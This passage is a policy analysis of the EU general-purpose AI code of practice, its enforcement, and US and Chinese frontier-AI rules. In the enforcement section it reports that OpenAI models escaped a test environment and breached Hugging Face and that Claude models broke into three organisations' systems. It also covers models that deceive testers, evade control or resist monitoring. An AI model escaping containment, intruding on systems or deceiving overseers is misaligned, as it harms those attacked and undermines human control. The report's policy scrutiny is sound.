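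The lobbying paper in the German register asked the code's authors to take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list too, for much the same reasons. It argued that the risk was not specific to advanced models, depended heavily on how a product used the model, and already fell under the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. The authors kept manipulation on the list, and the final description mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, so an industry request was not enough to remove a risk. But this request came one draft later than the one on discrimination, when restoring or removing a whole category would have been more disruptive, so comparing the two requests does not show that the authors ignored Google and Microsoft.

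At most, the public evidence shows that the two companies got what they asked for, and that the authors had a legal argument for the change that did not depend on the companies.

### The dispute over external evaluation

The authors' notes give a much clearer record of influence on the external evaluation requirements. The November draft said companies "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing" before release and suggested the AI Office as one possible tester. Some respondents wanted a stricter duty, while others wanted testing to be entirely voluntary. Providers said that there were too few capable evaluators, that the tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the duty might become a system of pre-approval.

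The December draft narrowed the duty to use external evaluators. A company needed them for a risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to do the evaluation itself. If it could not find a qualified evaluator, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also reject an evaluator's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. The drafters wrote that they made the revision in direct response to feedback, which came from both sides.

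The March draft made external assessment the default again, with exemptions for models that were similar to safe ones or derived from them. This change was much less strict than it sounds, because the December draft had also required external evaluation when a company could not show that its model added no risk. The March draft even dropped the rule that a company with a similarly safe model needed outside help if its own staff could not do the tests.

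The exemptions also became more precise. For example, a derived model qualified only if it scored no higher than the original on general capability tests, within a negligible margin of error. The authors had kept this exemption narrow because a broad definition of similarity would "potentially open a big loop-hole".

The draft also improved the evaluators' position. It required that they have enough time for rigorous work and suggested that 20 business days would be enough for most tests. Where necessary, they were to have access to a version of the model without safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. A company that found no evaluator had to count the lack of one as additional risk when it judged whether the model was acceptable, whereas in December a written justification had been enough.

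Providers obtained several concessions in the same draft, and the notes connect each one to a complaint:

- Because stakeholders still doubted that enough evaluators existed, the duty would not apply until November 2025.
- Because some worried about trade secrets, a company could turn down evaluators who would not protect confidential information, even if that left it with none.
- Because some objected to the AI Office as a possible tester, the authors stressed that companies could choose their own evaluators, provided these were qualified.

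Some technology associations still called the external risk assessments "burdensome", the law firm Slaughter and May reported after the draft came out. The lobbying paper in the German register proposed that the code encourage external assessment without requiring it, and only when the model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise, and the company could find a qualified evaluator. The encouragement would therefore not have applied to a leading developer with a strong internal team.

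The paper's legal argument relied on Recital 114, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, which mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The paper took this to mean that the company may choose between them. The code's drafters had read the recital as allowing the code to specify when external testing is appropriate. Their reading seems at least as natural, since a code meant to explain the Act's duties would add little if it left every "as appropriate" to the company. The paper's stronger argument was that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for judging their work.

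The final text kept the duty to have external evaluations, along with the exemptions. Companies can still turn away an evaluator who will not protect confidential information, and they can still proceed if they find nobody. They had opposed the duty since the first draft but failed to make external evaluation voluntary. There are no notes from this last round to show whether the requirement stayed because of civil society's support, the authors' own convictions or something else.

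The authors wrote in December that few respondents had objected to evaluation after release. Some later complained about a phrase requiring "non-restrictive" access to models, and the authors explained in March that ordinary access through a programming interface would be enough. The March draft also offered researchers free credits and protection from retaliation if they followed agreed rules. Under the final text, companies must still give suitable external evaluators free access after release, unless the model is similarly safe. These evaluations can find problems that the first tests missed, but only once the model is in use.

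### Safety researchers and rights groups

Siméon Campos of SaferAI considers the code a major success. He and the chapter's authors judge the chapter mainly by how it treats severe risks. There is a good case for their view. Every signatory with a model in scope has to assess loss of control, which many companies might otherwise leave out. The chapter also calls for serious elicitation and addresses the possibility that a model deceives its testers. Its rules on external evaluation survived three rounds of opposition. The authors are not neutral judges of their own work, but the comparison of the drafts supports them on these points.

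Rights groups focus on the people who encounter AI in everyday life. Gaia Marcus directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. Responding to the March draft, she called the code a crucial mechanism and said it had to reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them. She compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards directly so that they do not have to certify every vehicle separately. The comparison supports testing the model itself for discrimination, because a biased model can affect every product that contains it.

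Some critics go further and argue that the focus on extreme risks displaced fundamental rights. The drafts support this only in part. The list included weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and discrimination from the beginning, so the drafters did not add the extreme risks to replace discrimination. But they did narrow the list to risks specific to the most advanced models, which favours catastrophic risks over harms that older systems can also cause. Companies also have limited testing staff and are likely to put the mandatory risks first.

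The drafters' assurance that other rules would cover discrimination has become less convincing since March 2025, because the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems such as recruitment software will now apply only from December 2027. Until then, data protection and equality law still apply, but neither the code nor the Act's high-risk rules will require a developer to test for discrimination unless it decides that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination.

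## When does the code bind a company?

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The code is not part of the AI Act, so breaking it does not in itself lead to a fine. It has indirect force because Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to show how it evaluates and limits that risk, and the code is the only detailed method the Commission has accepted in advance.

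### What a signature changes

The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, first had to assess whether the code covers the Act's duties. Both found it adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Board was the only outside check at this stage, because the AI Office had chosen the code's authors and the Act defines the Office as the same body as the Commission, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

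A provider signs the code by submitting a form from someone senior enough to commit the company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can then rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission focuses on checking whether the provider follows it. A provider can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers.

Companies that do not sign the code have to explain more than those that do. They must report their measures to the AI Office and show how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they work. A company that rejected the code may therefore still have to justify each departure from it, although it can use a method other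 than a gap analysis if it persuades the Commission that the method is adequate.

### Reliance without a presumption

Descriptions of the code's legal effect differ. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's briefing, describes it as guidance that creates no binding obligations. An online wiki's article on the code attributes more legal effect to it, stating that regulators "will assume" that a provider following the code meets the corresponding legal requirements, which would amount to a presumption of conformity.

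Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act allow providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence in each grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with harmonised standards, so following a code does not give a provider that presumption.

In a dispute, the Commission would have to presume that a provider complied if it had followed a harmonised standard. Following the code would only give the provider good evidence of compliance, and the Commission could still conclude that its tests were inadequate. The Commission would find this awkward after declaring the code adequate, and signatories may rarely notice the difference while its enforcement policy is to focus on adherence to the code. But the Commission can change that policy without new legislation.

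A signatory that breaks the code may still comply with the Act if it can show that it met its legal duties in another way.

### Who has signed

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, Euronews reported in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission listed these signatories:

- **Signed the code (21):** Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM; OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha; and 12 others, namely ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.
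- **Signed only the Safety and Security chapter (1):** xAI, which has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it was not on the list of signatories. Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba were also missing, but a company's absence does not prove that it refused to sign. It may not offer a model in the EU that falls under these rules, or the Commission may not have confirmed its signature yet.

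The European Commission's earlier list had 28 names. By September 2026, eight were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and one was new. All the large developers were still listed. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them because they do not provide general-purpose models.

The total also overstates how many companies have promised to run the evaluations, because few signatories have models with systemic risk. Others may sign the Safety and Security chapter voluntarily, specifying which of their models it will cover. The signatures of a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, matter most for dangerous-capability and misalignment evaluations.

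### A provider that skips an external evaluation

Suppose a provider releases a model that sets new records on biology tests. Its own staff have run a trial with novices and judged the risk acceptable. Qualified external evaluators were available, but the provider asked none of them because it did not want to delay the release. Neither of the code's exemptions applies.

| | Signed the whole code | Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | Did not sign |
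|---|---|---|---|
| Has it broken a commitment? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What must it show about its tests? | That they satisfied Article 55 without an external evaluation | The same | That its whole approach satisfies Article 55 |
| Can it rely on the code for transparency and copyright? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the maximum fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | The same | The same |

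If the provider signed the whole code, the AI Office should quickly notice that no external evaluator tested the model, because the provider's report on the model has to explain why. The Office can ask questions informally or send a formal request under Article 91. Arguing that its own tests were excellent would not excuse the provider under the code, but it could be a defence under the Act, because Article 55 does not mention external evaluators. The Commission would then have to show that the internal tests fell short of the state of the art, or that the provider failed to assess or reduce a risk properly.

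The Commission could find out by testing the model under Article 92. The provider might then get an external evaluation after all, from experts it did not choose.

If the results raise serious concern, the Commission can use Article 93 to request safeguards or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider might offer during these talks to block detailed answers about pathogens until outside testers have checked its safeguards. The Commission can then make that offer legally binding by decision, but only on that provider.

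Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, ignoring a formal request, supplying misleading information, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The Act does not specify whether commitments should raise or lower the fine, so a history of following the code could reduce it, and deliberately breaking a commitment might increase it.

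In the first months after publication, the provider could also have asked for patience. The FAQ states that if signatories do not implement everything immediately, the AI Office will treat them as acting in good faith and help them improve. This leniency was meant for measures that take time to set up, such as better cybersecurity. It would be a poor excuse for a provider that had more than a year to find an evaluator.

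A provider that signed only the Safety and Security chapter also has the duty to use external evaluators, because that duty is in that chapter.

A provider that did not sign the code has a slight advantage in this dispute because it has not broken a commitment. It can argue that Article 55 lets the provider choose who does the testing. But it has to defend its entire approach to risk, and if it submits a gap analysis, the missing evaluation will be obvious. The Commission can use the same powers against it as against a signatory. A signatory that withdrew shortly before the release would be in the same position, and the Commission would probably notice the timing.

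### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

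*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests from the EU. Many of the requests were probably not about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security.

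Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access these developers give external evaluators and how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations. It also asked how they protect their models from theft and monitor how the models are used after release. External evaluation was therefore among the first subjects of enforcement, even though Article 55 does not mention it. Virkkunen did not name the companies questioned, so it is unclear whether the Commission asked the same questions of a company that had not signed the code.

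Providers must answer the Commission's requests. If a provider ignores one, the Commission can send another, and a provider that still does not reply risks a fine.

A second set of requests, in October, concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, after escaping a test environment. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

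Accounts conflict on how the Commission learned of the incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. But according to a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public.

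According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the two companies in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations may follow. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could start that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

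### Does the Act cover a model that escapes a test?

An investigation would face a legal difficulty because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they reach the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory to gather data, so it doesn't fit an accidental escape well, even though an attack on a real company has real-world effects.

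People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if it concerns models the companies already sell. A company that did not foresee that a model could escape a test may also have poorly assessed the risk of loss of control for its released models, which the exemption does not protect. The Commission would then use the escape as evidence and would not need to treat it as the offence. It also matters whether each model involved was already on the market at the time, because the exemption covers only testing before release.

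If the exemption covers the escapes, compliance with the code's rules on risks during development depends mostly on the signatories' goodwill. The code requires them to assess risks throughout development, but a company that failed to do this for a model it never released might not have infringed the Act.

### How much can the AI Office check?

The Office has few people to run evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September New York Times report that put the AI safety unit at about 40. The people who wrote the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can hire outside experts.

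Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who had questioned how the Commission chose the code's authors, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter urging EU leaders to fully enforce the Act and the code. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power use.

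This criticism applies especially to the external evaluation duty. The AI Office can see from a report that an external evaluation is missing. But it may need to run its own tests to check a provider's claim that its new model is "similarly safe", and with about 40 people it can do this for only a few models.

### The signatories' group and the next version

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the code consistently. It cannot amend the text, but it could affect what the text means in practice. For example, if its members agreed that a two-week test by a small consultancy counts as an adequate external evaluation, a company that did only that could cite the agreement. The Commission describes the taskforce as a body of signatories, so the civil society groups and independent evaluators who commented on the drafts have no obvious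 way to object.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives more detailed advice on Commitment 8 of the code, under which a provider decides who in the company is responsible for systemic risks. The commitment divides this work into overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report interprets the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers recommendations and a checklist. The report does not change the code, but a company that ignored the checklist would need a good reason. A similar checklist for external evaluations could settle many of the questions that the code leaves to providers.

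The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It can propose an update sooner if the technology or the risks change. In September 2026 the Commission was still inviting companies to sign the July 2025 text.

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating revisions to the code, but it gives nobody, including the nine authors, the right to draft them. The Office could appoint independent experts again, prepare changes itself or ask the signatories for proposals. Its FAQ mentions a possible "streamlined process" without naming an author. The choice matters because the appointed experts kept the external evaluation duty against the wishes of many providers, and a text that started in the taskforce might not have included it.

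The signatories will have to decide whether to sign the update, whoever writes it. They will have the same bargaining power as in 2025, when the Commission wanted the large US companies to join. They may even have more, because a company that rejects the new version can argue that it still follows the old one, which the Commission found adequate.

### Ways to harden or soften the duties

| Route | Who would write the text | Effect | Position in December 2026 |
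|---|---|---|---|
| General validity for the code | The Commission would have approved the experts' text | It might have extended the code to companies that had not signed | Closed since July 2026 |
| Common rules under Article 56 | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding rules for all providers | Available only if the AI Office finds the code inadequate |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | A presumption of conformity for those who follow it, and an end to reliance on the code | The Commission had not requested one by October 2026 |
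| Guidelines | The Commission | A stricter or looser reading of the existing duties | Possible at any time |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Any change to the duties, including their removal | Possible, but needs a majority in both |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the regulation, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. This closed the first route, under which the Commission could have kept the experts' text and given it wider force. The Commission now has to write common rules of its own, and must first reverse its finding that the code is adequate. That reversal would be easier to justify after a serious incident that the code failed to prevent, or if several important signatories withdrew. Withdrawals alone would not make the text inadequate, because the AI Office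 assesses whether it covers the duties in the Act.

A harmonised standard could be less strict than the code. Suppose the standards committee could not reach consensus on external evaluation and left it out. Once the Commission had cited the standard, a company that followed it would have a presumption of conformity without asking an outsider to test its model. Companies that tried and failed to make external evaluation voluntary in the code would therefore have a second chance.

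Guidelines are the quickest route. The Commission has already published some to accompany the code, covering key concepts. It could define "similarly safe" narrowly, so that more models need external evaluation, or broadly, so that few do.

Only Parliament and the Council can write external evaluation into Article 55 itself. They can act quickly when they agree. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a file dating from 2025, records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the final text on 8 July. But they had a deadline, because the duties on high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August. An amendment to Article 55 would have no such deadline, and opening the article for negotiation would also give providers a chance to ask for weaker duties.

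## Who writes the technical detail in the United States and China?

In the United States, the largest developers write most of the detail. California and New York make them publish a frontier framework and follow it, but leave its content almost entirely to them. Federal agencies offer voluntary guidance and testing. Since the summer of 2026, the White House has also had a secret framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. In China, a standards committee under the internet regulator writes detailed tests, mostly of chatbots' responses to users.

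### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each of them has to publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

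- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- choosing safeguards based on the results of its assessments
- reviewing those results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting model weights from theft
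- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure staff carry all this out
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight

The law sets no minimum for any of these. A company that uses only its own staff could arguably satisfy the point on third parties by saying so, whereas the EU code requires external evaluation unless an exemption applies.

The law requires a company to comply with whatever framework it has written. If a framework promises a trial with novices before every major release and the company skips one, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, even though no legislator asked for that test. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", the attorney general would struggle to prove a breach, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. A company can also change its framework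 if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For a company with revenues of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is only 0.005% of revenue, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3%.

Publication puts some pressure on companies in the other direction. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much third parties took part when it releases a new model. Competitors, customers and researchers can compare these reports, although the company may redact trade secrets and security details.

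SB 53 covers loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's or user's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the thresholds in the framework concern "capabilities", so a company could test whether its model can evade control without testing whether it tends to.

The rules on incidents address misaligned conduct more directly. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if a model deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exclusion makes sense, because companies might run fewer such tests if they had to report every one that provoked deception. It also means the state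 may first hear of a model's tendency to deceive after the model has deceived its developer outside a test.

### Who drafted SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener had already proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required third-party audits and a way to shut models down, barred the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, and created a board to oversee compliance. Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 on it.

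Three advocacy groups sponsored the new bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the organisations on each side. The supporters included trade unions, the University of California and AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research. The opponents were mostly business associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The lists include no leading AI developer, though Anthropic had publicly endorsed the bill the day before the analysts verified the lists. Other developers may have preferred to leave the lobbying to their associations.

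The sponsors presented the lack of technical standards as an advantage. They wrote that the bill "simply requires companies to be transparent" about their approaches, and that its demands were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association, still called the bill impractical. It objected in particular to the inclusion of "highly abstract risks" such as evading human control, for which it said the bill offered no clear technical criteria. The bill does lack such criteria, but writing them into the statute would have given companies less freedom than they have now.

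The bill's external checks were weakened as it moved through the legislature. One version required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the enacted law requires none. The sponsors also said the attorney general would be able to change which developers the law covers. Under the final text, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, starting in January 2027, so updating the technical threshold takes another act of the legislature.

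### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought the Act into line with California's law. She signed these in March 2026. Large developers must now "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty is the same as in California.

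New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, has broad power to make rules under the Act. It could specify what an adequate capability assessment involves, which nobody in California's government can do without new legislation. But New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Governor Hochul said the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

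The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. But *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), from the local radio station WRFA, reports that developers have to register from November 2026.

### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* explains that such an order cannot displace a state law by itself; that takes a federal statute, or a binding rule that Congress has authorised an agency to make. Until then, state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them. The department has intervened in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, but that case concerns Colorado's law on algorithmic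 discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress released a discussion draft that would temporarily pre-empt some state AI laws.

SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's incident reporting rules, provided its standards are at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal text and fails to meet it violates California law. A federal guidance document could therefore gain legal force without a vote in Congress, though only for incident reports and not for evaluations.

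### Federal guidance from NIST

Most federal guidance on testing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's AI center began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The institute's main text on severe risks is NIST AI 800-1, which covers managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. NIST released a first public draft in July 2024, received comments from companies, academics and civil society groups, and released a second in January 2025. Both drafts recommend practices for each of their objectives, which include anticipating how people might misuse a model, measuring that risk and managing it before release.

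The second draft added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and gave advice to companies other than the original developer. It also put more weight on marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people can already do without it. This answered a common worry among developers of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) that the guidance would blame a model for providing information available in any library.

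This guidance is advisory and concerns people who misuse a model, so a company could follow every recommendation without running a misalignment evaluation. It could still become binding on a particular company because California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use national standards. If a developer committed in its framework to following NIST AI 800-1, the state could penalise it for failing to do so.

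The center also tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. It signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, according to an online wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples. According to the same page, the center is also responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it has to develop ways to measure AI risks while resisting some of the rules that might require those measurements.

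The center's position weakened in 2026. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause may have had exceptions at first, since the center's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released two weeks after the order. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

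Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money. Without published reports, outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right.

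### The secret framework

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to write a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and a voluntary framework for early government access to some models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, which is designed together with AI developers, the government gets access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. NIST's director has only a consulting role in this work.

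Companies influenced the order before Trump signed it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final figure was 30.

The administration finished the framework on 1 August and decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that three days later it went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who were briefed on those meetings and spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security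 environments, and detailed logs record who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

The framework excludes open models. This is a strange gap in a pre-release review, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The order's wording also focuses on cyber capabilities, so a model that set new records in biology but was mediocre at hacking might never become a covered model. The framework's broader reference to national security could include such a model, but nobody outside the briefings can check whether it does.

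People in the industry told Semafor that secrecy may also keep companies that were not briefed from taking part in the review, because they know too little about it (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework's text published.

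Keeping some of the technical detail classified is reasonable, since a list of specific hacking tests could help attackers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts this, along with the case for reviewing models before release. But she points out that the government has long published thresholds for exporting encryption and computer hardware while keeping its own methods of assessment secret. This let developers look up whether a product was covered instead of having to ask, as they do under the new framework.

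The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). It also reached an agreement with the group in September. In November the White House's cyber office nevertheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

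### Is it licensing?

The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. It launched the model broadly after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July.

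Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. He made the argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that no single step amounted to licensing, but that a company would find it hard to refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank, but critics of regulation have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto involuntary regime of licensing or pre-approval.

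In a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Two people cited in the report said the government had begun to decide which organisations get early access.

The two cases show that the government can get a model withdrawn or delayed even when the model has not failed any public standard. They are not much evidence of a system, though, and one was a request. This approach is harsher than licensing in one respect, because a company that completes the 30-day review has no published assurance that export controls will not follow. Under licensing, a company can normally rely on its licence if it meets the conditions.

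Trump added another voluntary arrangement in September, when he asked leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor them.

### The bills in Congress

A federal statute could settle who sets the tests and who is qualified to run them. De Mooy writes that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The narrower AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. Conner mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at a clearer process for restricting models.

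Anthropic wrote its own draft AI safety bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

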